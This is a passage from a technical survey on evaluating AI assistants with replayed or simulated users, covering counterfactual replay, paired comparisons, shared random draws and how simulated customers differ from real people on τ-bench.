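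Li and colleagues also tried questions that people had rewritten to stand alone, and in most comparisons these did worse than the automatic rewrites. The human versions were longer and added details that confused the models. Even a perfect rewrite would still follow the original questioner's train of thought. Someone who has just learned that the model cannot name the band's first song would be unlikely to ask how "Punch in the Face" fared, and the rewritten question gives the model the name it had failed to find.

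A replay can also keep the user's words and adjust the assistant's. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the parts of a conversation that led a model to its output, keeps regenerated replies close to the logged ones. The log determines whether each assistant turn is a message or a tool call. For a message, the model drafts four versions, and the procedure keeps the one most similar to the original. When every draft has the wrong type, typically because the model called a tool where the logged assistant had asked for missing information, the procedure adds an instruction that forces the right type. With two small models, this happened in 16.4% to 20.2% of assistant turns. The resulting conversations are coherent, which suits a study of how models use their context. In a comparison of policies, the same procedure would make B ask which booking the customer meant, which would remove the difference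 the airline wants to measure.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the timing of replayed user requests for coding assistants, noting that replay on a fixed schedule goes wrong when a new assistant takes a different path. The method derives the user's requests and the circumstances that prompted them from each recorded session. A language model then monitors the new assistant and releases each request, in the original order, only when its circumstances arise. If no request fits, the model sends nothing and the assistant continues working.

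The weakness of this arrangement appears when the new assistant does something the recorded user never saw. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) examined 178 replays with this kind of user. In 96.1% of them, the replayed user let the assistant continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Kim and colleagues also compared an assistant that repeated the actions the real user had objected to with one that avoided them. The careful assistant should do better, since it gives the user less to correct, but it won only 55.6% of comparisons, which is consistent with chance. It won 66.3% with a simulated user that they built from the person's goals rather than their recorded messages. They were testing a rival to their own design, and a language model labelled the passive turns, where the replayed user failed to step in. Still, the 96.1% figure suggests that nearly every replay reached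 a point where the recorded messages were no longer useful.

### When borrowed user turns change the verdict

The mismatch in the flight example also occurs with booking systems. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines a standard test built on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as finding restaurants and booking taxis. In the paper's example, the original assistant asks about price and the user answers, "Expensive would be great." The tested system asks about the area of town instead, but receives the same logged answer.

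Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise coherent exchanges. It gave the replayed dialogues about 83 out of 100, the dialogues with their simulated user about 97, and the original human dialogues 93.1. All three systems they compared completed more tasks with the simulated user than under replay, but the order of the top two changed. MTTOD led UBAR by 85.4% to 82.8% under replay, while UBAR led by 92.0% to 91.0% with the simulated user. These gaps are small and no real users took part, so the result shows that the ranking depends on the evaluation method, but not which ranking is right.

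*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested replay more directly, using scenarios that check whether an assistant keeps track of requirements that build up over a conversation. In one, the owner of a small bakery plans a modest partnership with a coffee shop, then adds daily deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and an online store, and finally asks for a rollout plan. The assistant passes only if its last reply points out that the whole plan is too much for a business of that size.

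On the same 200 cases, average pass rates under several methods were fairly close:

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Model writes only the last reply to a ready-made conversation | 32.5% |
| Replayed user turns | 35.0% |
| Simulated user that adapts to the replies | 36.5% |
| Fixed disclosure | 43.5% |

Under fixed disclosure, templates state each scenario's facts on schedule, regardless of what the assistant writes. Chen and colleagues think this made the test easier, because the templates never paraphrase a requirement, mention it at an awkward moment or leave it out, as a simulated user may. Replay and the adaptive user differ by only three cases in 200, which might suggest that replay is a harmless shortcut.

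An average pass rate can stay almost the same even when many verdicts change, because passes that become failures offset failures that become passes. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the adaptive user. They then replayed one model's user turns to the other. Models that had failed now passed in 45.8% of cases when given the user turns from a successful conversation, and models that had passed now failed in 54.2% of cases when given the turns from a failed one. When a model received the user turns from its own earlier conversation, the verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases.

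Transferring the whole prefix, including the other model's replies, had a larger effect. The second model wrote only the last reply, and its verdict changed to match the first model's in 62.5% of cases in one direction and 60.4% in the other. No verdict changed when a model received its own prefix.

This is likely because user turns reflect the replies that prompted them. If one assistant warns the baker about staffing, the simulated user's next message may answer that warning, and a second assistant that reads the message is reminded of staffing without having raised it itself.

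Chen and colleagues chose pairs of models whose verdicts differed, so these percentages do not estimate how often replay would change a verdict in general. Choosing pairs this way also selects some verdicts that were partly luck and might have changed in any new conversation. The 3.6% control does not measure this effect because it reuses the same user turns, which leaves out variation between conversations with the simulated user. But the gap between 3.6% and roughly 50% is large, and it appears in both directions. An evaluator who replays one model's conversations to several others should expect the source model to influence which models pass, even when the averages look right.

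### What fixed user messages can identify

Replay is well suited to the narrower question of how an assistant's own earlier replies affect what it writes later, given the same user messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used it for this purpose in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They started from completed conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged.", and had the model write the last reply again.

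Let $a$ be the original replies, $a'$ the edited ones, $x^*$ the logged user messages and $x'$ the messages the user would have written after seeing $a'$. Writing $R$ for the expected score, the full effect of changing the replies splits into two parts:

$$R(x',a')-R(x^*,a)=\underbrace{R(x^*,a')-R(x^*,a)}_{\text{effect with user messages fixed}}+\underbrace{R(x',a')-R(x^*,a')}_{\text{effect of the user adapting}}.$$

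Replay measures only the part of the effect that occurs with the user messages fixed. The researchers state that their results exclude any adaptation by the user. The difference between the replay effect and the effect with a real user can be large. For example, if A's question about the booking is replaced with "Acknowledged." but the logged reply "Yes, the Tuesday one" stays, a model can probably still move the right flight, so the replay effect is close to zero. A real customer who received only "Acknowledged." would never have named the booking.

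Across 2,973 conversations, erasing the model's earlier replies raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.041. Scores rose by 0.223 when the task was to call software functions but fell by 0.133 when it was to write code, where the model's earlier drafts may have been useful. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Shortening the conversation did not explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 when a single "Acknowledged." replaced each reply and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the original reply's length.

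The researchers also replaced one of the model's replies at a time, replayed the later user messages and let the model generate its later replies again. In 63.7% of the 237 conversations tested, all of which had gone worse than when the model received the whole task at once, replacing at least one reply improved the result. This figure is somewhat inflated, because each conversation offered about six chances to improve on a poor result. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had an effect in the same direction in all three runs. It would be risky to conclude that a particular reply caused a conversation to go badly, but the average effect of 0.148 per replacement shows that a model's own replies can worsen its performance.

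Replaying the same user requests in the same order can show which of two policies better handles its own earlier text, but not which one would have led its users to make better requests.

### When users would have written the same thing anyway

Replay gives the right answer for a whole conversation if the user's next message does not depend on the assistant's replies:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,a_1,\dots,x_t,a_t)=P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

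Engineers rely on the same condition when they test a new video-streaming algorithm on recorded network speeds. *CausalSim* (2022) calls it the "exogenous trace" assumption, meaning that the choices under test must not affect the recording. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) formalizes it by dividing the state of the world into a part that decisions can change and a part that consists of outside inputs. If the tester also knows how decisions and inputs combine to produce an outcome, a log of the inputs is enough to test any policy.

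In some conversations, the user's messages barely depend on the model's replies. A user who pastes in a report chapter by chapter for translation will send chapter three however chapter two was translated, unless the translation is so bad that they give up. Scripted tests remove the dependence by design. Ye and colleagues use fixed user messages in their long Chinese conversations, in which the user mentions a cat and much later asks for flowers. Each model can therefore write its own replies without creating a mismatch that the test designers did not intend.

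Ordinary chat is less suitable for replay. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts the user messages in WildChat by purpose: 27.07% open a conversation, 40.40% make a new request, and 31.28% ask the assistant to try again, mostly with feedback on what was wrong. Excluding opening messages, about 43% of user messages ask for another attempt. An assistant that got the task right the first time would still receive the logged request to try again under replay.

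Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats are self-contained, meaning that an assistant can answer them without seeing anything earlier. These turns are not always safe to replay, because the user may have written them in response to something a particular assistant did. For example, a customer may ask "What does it cost to cancel a booking?" only because B has just moved the wrong flight. A turn that depends on context can also be safe to replay. In one of the conversations that Huang and colleagues examined, a user who had asked for code using one method of plotting data later wrote, "use t-SNE instead", naming another method. That message would make sense after a reply from any assistant that did as the user first asked.

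An evaluator could have a person or a judge model mark each user turn that no longer fits, then discard the conversations containing those turns. The remaining conversations are easier to read, but this method removes conversations because of what the policy did in them. In A's log, it would discard the 180 conversations in which B guessed wrong and the next turn exposed the mistake. B succeeds in 800 of the remaining 820, or 97.6%, whereas real customers would get the right flight 90% of the time.

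## Giving each policy the same simulated user

If an evaluator discards conversations where a logged user turn no longer fits the policy's reply, mostly easy conversations remain. A simulated user avoids this problem by responding to what each policy says. However, the two policies then receive different messages after the opening one, so the evaluator has to match the setup of the simulated user that generates them.

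### What to hold fixed

The table lists what an evaluator can freeze, using the flight customer as an example.

| What to freeze | For the flight customer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the Tuesday flight moved to Wednesday |
| Private facts | There are two bookings, one on Tuesday and one on Friday |
| Persona | In a hurry, writes short messages |
| Opening message | A request to fly a day later than planned |
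| Disclosure rule | Name the Tuesday booking only if the assistant asks or changes the wrong one |
| Stopping rule | Leave once the Tuesday flight has moved, or after ten messages |
| Model version | One dated release of the language model that plays the customer |
| Temperature | How much chance enters the model's choice of words |
| Random seed | The number that starts the random-number generator |

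*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) kept most of this fixed while comparing nine language models on 2,620 problems. Each problem has a vague opening request, two to four facts that the user initially withholds, and a set of online tools for the assistant. Qwen3-32B plays every user at a temperature of 0.7 or 0.8 and makes two follow-up requests after the first. It sees the conversation but not the assistant's tool calls, and each request can take up to ten messages.

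The model version matters because two models can play the same user quite differently, even if both play it well. On a separate set of 322 problems, Gholami and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B play the user with the same assistant. A judge model rated their overall quality almost equally, at 0.858 and 0.862 out of 1. But Qwen3-32B mentioned about twice as many names and other specifics per turn (1.98 against 0.98), so an assistant would have had more precise requests to satisfy. An evaluator who uses a company's hosted model as the simulator therefore has to watch for unannounced updates, because a policy tested in June may otherwise face a different simulated user from one tested in March.

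Traits that vary from user to user take a little more care to match. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiation agents, gives every agent the same numbered scenarios. It draws the other party's stance, urgency and opening harshness from separate streams of random numbers, so changing how one trait is drawn doesn't affect the others. Negotiations in the same scenario still take different courses with different agents.

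### When the same instructions lead to different treatment

Giving two policies a simulator with the same prompt does not ensure that both get the same help. In one ToolTurns problem, the user asks when a big game takes place but withholds that they mean a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October. Gemma 4 asked which sport the user had in mind and received the missing facts. GPT-4o-mini gave the date of a playoff game without asking, and the simulated user corrected it with the same facts. When GPT-4o-mini then failed to find the schedule, the simulated user supplied a date and an opponent that had appeared nowhere in the conversation.

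GPT-OSS asked the right question but made up a schedule. The simulated user could not see the tool results and treated the schedule as real, so both of its follow-up requests were about a game with an invented date.

A real fan might also have corrected GPT-4o-mini, so that disclosure is not clearly a fault, but it makes the problem a weaker test of whether an assistant asks for what it needs. The follow-up requests depart further from matched conditions because the simulator writes them to suit each conversation. As a result, two thirds of the requests that count towards a model's score can differ between models. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that the measured difficulty depends on both the assistant's ability and the simulated user's choices.

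A stopping rule can also affect one policy more than another. A ToolTurns request ends when the assistant calls a function named "finish". In 56.1% of its conversations, GPT-OSS wrote at least one final answer as ordinary text instead, and the simulated user kept talking. As a result, the judge model in the basketball problem checked an answer about food against a question about the starting time.

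Errors like these distort a comparison only if they differ between policies, and the part that differs is the policy-specific bias. A simulator that is too helpful and adds five points to every score leaves the gap between two policies unchanged. But suppose a third airline assistant, policy C, answers the opening request with "Happy to help!" and waits. Perhaps 30% of real customers would then name their booking, while a talkative simulated customer does so 90% of the time. That could add up to 60 points to C's success rate but nothing to A's, because A asks for the booking anyway.

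### Checking and repairing the user's turns

Gholami and colleagues try to catch the simulator's bad messages before the assistant sees them. After the simulator drafts a message, the same language model checks it for eleven faults, such as repeating an earlier request, ignoring a question or attributing an invented fact to the assistant. If it finds a fault, it rewrites the message.

In a test on 1,272 drafts, the checker flagged 543 (42.7%) and the model rewrote 536 of them. In a blind human comparison of 120 drafts with their rewrites, the rewrite won 76 times (63.3%). The benefit depended on the fault. When a draft was flagged for ignoring what the assistant wrote, the rewrite won 26 of 34 comparisons. When it was flagged only for reusing a sentence pattern, the rewrite won 27 of 47, which is close to chance. Such flags made up about 40% of the total, so 42.7% overstates how often the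 simulated user did something seriously wrong. When a draft was flagged for wordiness, the original won 14 of 19, perhaps because the rewrite cut useful content.

None of the eleven faults covers volunteering a withheld fact that the assistant never asked for, and the checker also missed the invented basketball date. The 1,272 drafts all came from conversations with a single assistant. The test is therefore good evidence that repairs improve individual messages, but it does not measure whether different assistants get equal treatment.

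### Letting fixed rules choose the user's action

Chen and colleagues take the choice of what to disclose away from the language model. Their simulator, BRIDGE, plays the users in TurnFlow, such as the owner of the overstretched bakery. Each scenario file contains an opening message, the user's facts and constraints, and an ordered list of aims, each tied to the facts the user should disclose at that stage. After the opening message, every user turn takes three steps:

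1. A language model reads the assistant's latest reply, along with the current aim, the recent conversation and any relevant hidden constraints. It records what the assistant did and asked, which criteria the reply meets, what information is missing and whether the reply breaks a constraint.
2. Fixed rules, in a set order of priority, turn this record into an action and the facts to include. Possible actions include correcting the assistant, supplying information, exposing a contradiction, pressing a constraint and closing the topic.
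3. A language model puts the action into words that suit the persona.

In symbols, with $f$ for the reader, $g$ for the rules and $h$ for the writer,

$$z_t=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad u_t=g(z_t),\qquad x_{t+1}\sim h(\cdot\mid u_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The record $z_t$ includes the current aim. Because $g$ is ordinary code, two replies that produce the same record lead to the same action $u_t$, even if they are worded differently.

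In the flight example, A's question would produce a record with an open question, and the rules would have the customer name the Tuesday booking. B's wrong guess would produce a record with a broken constraint, and the customer would object. C's "Happy to help!" contains no question, so a rule has to specify whether the customer volunteers the booking. The evaluator can read and change that rule, which is hard to do with a language model's tendencies.

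A simulated user can treat every policy consistently and still be unrealistic. If the rule has the customer volunteer the booking every time, C still gets more help than real customers would give it. The reader $f$ is also a language model, and it could misread one policy's style more often than another's.

Chen and colleagues tested whether BRIDGE keeps to its scenarios by comparing it with two simpler simulated users on 40 of those scenarios. All three used the same language model and talked to the same assistant. The prompt-only user received the whole scenario and chose what to disclose. The preassigned user followed a turn-by-turn plan that ignored the assistant's replies. A conversation passed a manual check only if the user posed the intended final problem, disclosed every critical fact, and did not give away the answer or contradict itself.

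The prompt-only user passed 3 of the 40 scenarios, the preassigned user passed 14, and BRIDGE passed 35. The preassigned user passed 6 of the 8 scenarios in which the goal changed partway through, but failed all 16 in which the assistant had to keep track of changing details or satisfy several constraints at once.

In one scenario, the user is choosing a children's camp on a budget of 500 yuan that must not clash with a Saturday swimming lesson, and only one camp qualifies. The prompt-only user moved the lesson and raised the budget, which left no conflict for the assistant to notice. The preassigned user said the right camp was the only option, then chose another in the last turn. The BRIDGE user kept both constraints, gradually developed a plausible preference for the wrong camp and finally chose it, so a good assistant had to object.

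The difference between 35 and 3 is far too large to be due to chance, though Chen and colleagues designed BRIDGE to meet this standard. The result shows that a prompt alone is a poor way to keep a simulated user on script. Because the study used only one assistant, it does not directly measure whether departures from the script favour some assistants over others.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test more directly relevant to comparing assistants. In 100 scenarios, they replaced the Google model that reads and writes for BRIDGE with one from OpenAI or DeepSeek, without changing the rules. The table shows the pass rates of four assistants, each labelled with its developer's name.

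| Model inside BRIDGE | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 43% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| OpenAI | 43% | 36% | 33% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 34% | 33% | 29% |

No assistant's score changed by more than 4 points, and the ranking stayed the same. Google's assistant gained no obvious advantage from a simulated user built on a Google model. But the gap between the top two grew from 5 to 10 points because their scores moved in opposite directions. With only 100 scenarios, that could be due to chance. Evaluators should still check how much the gap changes, since small changes in each score can add up.

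### What pairing gains

If both policies face the same 400 scenarios, the evaluator can subtract their scores within each scenario before averaging. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the two scores on a scenario, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Expanding the square gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Var}(Y_A-Y_B)&=\mathbb E\Big[\big((Y_A-\mu_A)-(Y_B-\mu_B)\big)^2\Big]\\&=\mathrm{Var}(Y_A)+\mathrm{Var}(Y_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A,Y_B).\end{aligned}$$

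The covariance is positive when both policies tend to succeed and fail on the same scenarios. Dividing the variance by the number of scenarios and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average difference.

Suppose A succeeds in 60% of the 400 scenarios and B in 55%. A score that is either 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for A and 0.2475 for B. If the policies had faced separate sets of 400 scenarios, the standard error would be

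$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24+0.2475}{400}}\approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points. With the same scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is $0.5\sqrt{0.24\times0.2475}\approx0.122$, and the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24+0.2475-2\times0.122}{400}}\approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 points. The 5-point gap goes from 1.4 standard errors, which is easy to put down to chance, to 2.0, around the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 800 scenarios per policy.

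In this example, both policies succeed in about 181 scenarios and both fail in about 121. Only A succeeds in 59, and only B in 39. The 302 scenarios with matching results give little evidence about which policy is better, and pairing keeps their varying difficulty out of the comparison.

This gain requires no additional runs when both policies have already run on the same scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired standard errors whenever practical, because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. If an evaluator invents ten customers from a single logged conversation, the results for those customers are probably correlated. Miller gives a version of the paired standard error for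 such related groups of questions.

Pairing does not remove bias. If the simulated customer volunteers information that only policy C needs, a paired comparison gives a more precise but still biased estimate of the difference between policies.

### Variation between scenarios and between runs

Two things make the measured difference uncertain. Another set of scenarios might suit one policy better, and another run of the same scenario might turn out differently, because both the policy and the simulated user choose their words partly at random. Let $p_A(i)$ and $p_B(i)$ be the probabilities that A and B succeed in scenario $i$. With $n$ scenarios and $R$ independent runs of each policy per scenario, the squared standard error is

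$$\frac1n\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(p_A(i)-p_B(i)\big)}_{\text{between scenarios}}+\frac1R\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_i\big[p_A(i)(1-p_A(i))+p_B(i)(1-p_B(i))\big]}_{\text{between runs}}\Big].$$

Repeated runs shrink only the second term. In the example with 400 scenarios, the bracket adds up to 0.244 for a single run. Suppose 0.036 of this comes from differences between scenarios and 0.208 from differences between runs. Running every scenario four times would reduce the standard error from 2.5 to 1.5 points, but further runs could not bring it much below 1.0. Running 1,600 different scenarios once each would take the same number of conversations and reduce it to 1.2, so adding scenarios is better if they are easy to write. An evaluator who treats four runs of 400 scenarios as 1,600 separate scenarios will wrongly report a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 1.5.

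In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) checked whether a shared random seed removes the variation between runs. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays customers with requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Outcomes of runs with the same seed correlated at 0.34 to 0.55 across all tasks, similar to the 0.5 in the example above, but the correlation within a task was about zero. All of the agreement came from some tasks being harder than others, and the seed contributed nothing.

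The simulator's temperature was 0, at which a model should always pick the most probable next word, but its first message still differed in 59% of same-seed pairs. A common cause of such differences is that computers running a large model round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. This can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable, which can also change the text that follows.

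Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on repeated runs. To test a change to their assistant's instructions, they run the old and new versions six times each on about 32 tasks and keep the change if the new version has at least four more successes in total. In their simulations, this rule kept 81% of changes that halved the failure rate on half of the tasks the assistant had been failing. It also kept 31% of changes with no effect, so they test the accumulated changes again on 200 separate tasks.

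### Sharing the random draws

There is a more thorough way to share chance than setting a seed. At each step, a language model assigns a probability $D_k$ to every possible next token $k$, and a sampler picks one at random. In *Gumbel-max* sampling, the sampler draws a random number $U_k$ for every token and picks

$$\arg\max_k\,\{\log D_k+U_k\}.$$

The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with probability exactly $D_k$. An evaluator can save the numbers and reuse them with another model.

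*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens, "A" and "B". Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in one set, and 0.7 and 0.3 in another. If a draw picks "A" under the first set, the same draw must also pick "A" under the second, where "A" is more likely. The two choices therefore differ only 10% of the time, compared with 46% for separate draws. Each set still produces "A" as often as it would alone.

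Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Shared draws leave the expected difference in scores unchanged, but they can make two models succeed or fail together on a given question. This increases the covariance between their scores, so the measured difference varies less between runs. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, comparing two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same accuracy. For more closely related models, the reduction reached 75%. Very different models showed essentially no reduction, because their scores were uncorrelated even with shared draws.

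The method also requires access to the models' token probabilities and, in its basic form, a shared token vocabulary. It suits a developer comparing two versions of one assistant better than a customer choosing between assistants from different companies.

Shared draws can change the ranking itself when models are compared by pairwise preferences. Corvelo Benz and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two prompts. Each prompt has one good and one bad reply. The table gives each model's probability of writing the good reply and its average win rate against the other two. Neither model wins when both replies are good or both are bad.

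| Model | Good reply, first prompt | Good reply, second prompt | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 3 ranks first with separate draws and model 1 with shared draws, and more data would not resolve the disagreement. The order under shared draws matches the models' average chances of writing a good reply, which are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695 for models 1, 2 and 3. The rankings conflict because a win rate counts a tie the same as a loss. For a fixed prompt with two possible replies, wins minus losses is the same under both methods, so counting a tie as half a win would remove the conflict here.

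The effect was smaller in an experiment with 500 real chat questions and GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were separate, but ranked first alone when they were shared.

### When two conversations diverge

These experiments covered single replies. The benefit of shared draws over a whole conversation must largely be inferred, but there are good reasons to expect it to be smaller.

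In the flight example, one simulated customer is answering A's question while the other is reacting to B's mistake. Their next-word probabilities therefore differ, much like those of two very different models, so shared draws do little to align their word choices. An extra word in one message also misaligns the draws. If one customer begins with "Sorry," the draw that picked "Tuesday" in the other message applies to a different place in the sentence.

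Something similar happens within a single text. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a sea captain named Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same draws. The two stories matched for several sentences, up to the discovery of a magical island, and then diverged. Lyra lost everything for gold, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. On average, reused draws still kept regenerated text closer to the original than fresh draws did. A question and a wrong booking differ far more than two names do, so the customers' replies should diverge sooner.

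Zhang and colleagues found a near-zero correlation within tasks, which fits this reasoning but does not prove it. Their seeds did not reproduce even the first message, so the result does not test properly shared draws.

An evaluator could instead attach the random draws to events in the conversation. Sakib (2026) does this in *Luck Is Not Skill* for an office assistant whose tools sometimes fail. The tool, the record it acts on and the number of earlier attempts determine whether a call fails, so two runs that reach the same call by different routes encounter the same fault. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ be the variance in the score due to the faults alone, and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ the remaining variance, including that from the assistant's own random choices. For two runs of the same assistant, sharing the faults reduces the variance of the difference in scores from $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$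 to $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$.

However, developers should be careful about using the scores for training. Sakib constructs a case in which sharing makes the comparison of scores 9% less variable but more than doubles the variance of the training update. In the actual training runs, sharing tool faults raised final success by 5.1 points on average but missed Sakib's preregistered target for learning speed.

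The same idea could apply to a simulated customer. Suppose each customer gets a single "hurry" score, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and keeps it with either policy. Lower scores mean more hurry. Customers below 0.1 leave when A asks a question, and those below 0.5 fail to notice a wrong booking by B. As before, B guesses wrong 20% of the time. Each policy then fails 10% of customers, and both fail the same customer 2% of the time, compared with 1% if the scores were drawn separately for each policy. The variance of the difference falls from 0.18 to 0.16, so the comparison needs about 11% fewer conversations for the same precision. The reduction is small because B usually guesses right, so most customers who would leave A would have no trouble with B.

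## How simulated users differ from real ones

Giving two simulated customers the same goals, rules and random draws makes them similar without making them more realistic. The behavioural gap is the measured difference between what simulated and real users do in the same task. The most direct way to measure it is to repeat an existing test with people in place of the simulator and everything else unchanged.

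Two teams did this in early 2026 with τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used to test shared random seeds. τ-bench has 165 customer-service tasks, 50 for an airline and 115 for an online shop. Each task comes with instructions for the customer, a database of bookings or orders, and company rules that the assistant must follow. The assistant talks to the customer and uses software tools to look things up and make changes. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The program also searches the assistant's messages for facts the customer needed to hear (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). The conversation scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

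For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers, including four trained specifically to imitate users or people in general. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

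### Politer and more forthcoming

The table compares the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer with those the participants wrote. A short message has at most three words, and the other rows count messages containing words and phrases such as "please", "I think" or "instead".

| Share of user messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |
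| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight. Zhou and colleagues present this as a case of simulated users giving more information than people do. But both gave the same name and postcode, and the assistant found the order only for GPT-4o. Either the assistant handles full sentences better than fragments, or it failed with the participant by chance.

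People also complain differently from simulated users. When the assistant pulled up the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested another booking to start with.

Seshadri and colleagues found similar habits in the shop tasks. Their simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. But the number of turns and the average message length were about the same for both, so the wordiness of simulated users may depend on the set-up.

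### The User-Sim Index

To rank the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into the User-Sim Index. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how the user gives out information, how the user asks for or expresses clarity, and reactions associated with errors. Each averages several measures like those in the table. If $M$ is the simulator's value on a measure and $H$ is the human value, the score for that measure is

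$$\text{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

The score is 100 when the values are equal. GPT-4o scores $2\times15.3/(49.0+15.3)$, or 48 out of 100, for politeness and only 7 for its share of short messages.

The next score concerns whether the assistant succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, based on the average success rate across all simulators, and compute the calibration error

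$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{5}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|,$$

where $S_b$ is the set of tasks in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and $\hat p$ is the success rate in that band. The last score, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's. It is 100 minus the average difference between them, as a percentage of the rating scale. With $D_1$ to $D_4$ for the behaviour scores, the index is

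$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big).$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling because people also differ. The table shows the components for people and four of the simulators. UserLM-8B is one of the specially trained models.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
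|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 48.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 60.3 |

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, although OpenAI's models tended to improve with capability.

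The index weights style and success rates equally, and simulators do worst on style, which accounts for about 7 of the nearly 17 points separating DeepSeek-V3.1 from people. One of the eight style measures is how often the user types a dash, which probably matters little to the assistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest scores in the study, yet it reproduced people's success rates as closely as one group of participants reproduced another's. An evaluator who needs only an average success rate could reasonably prefer Claude to DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude's success rates could still differ from people's on individual tasks, because the calibration error compares averages within each band.

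Zhou and colleagues also ran five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant. Their ranking by index stayed the same except that GPT-4o moved above GPT-5-mini. No people talked to the Gemini assistant, so the comparison still used the human conversations with GPT-5.2.

### An easier test for the assistant

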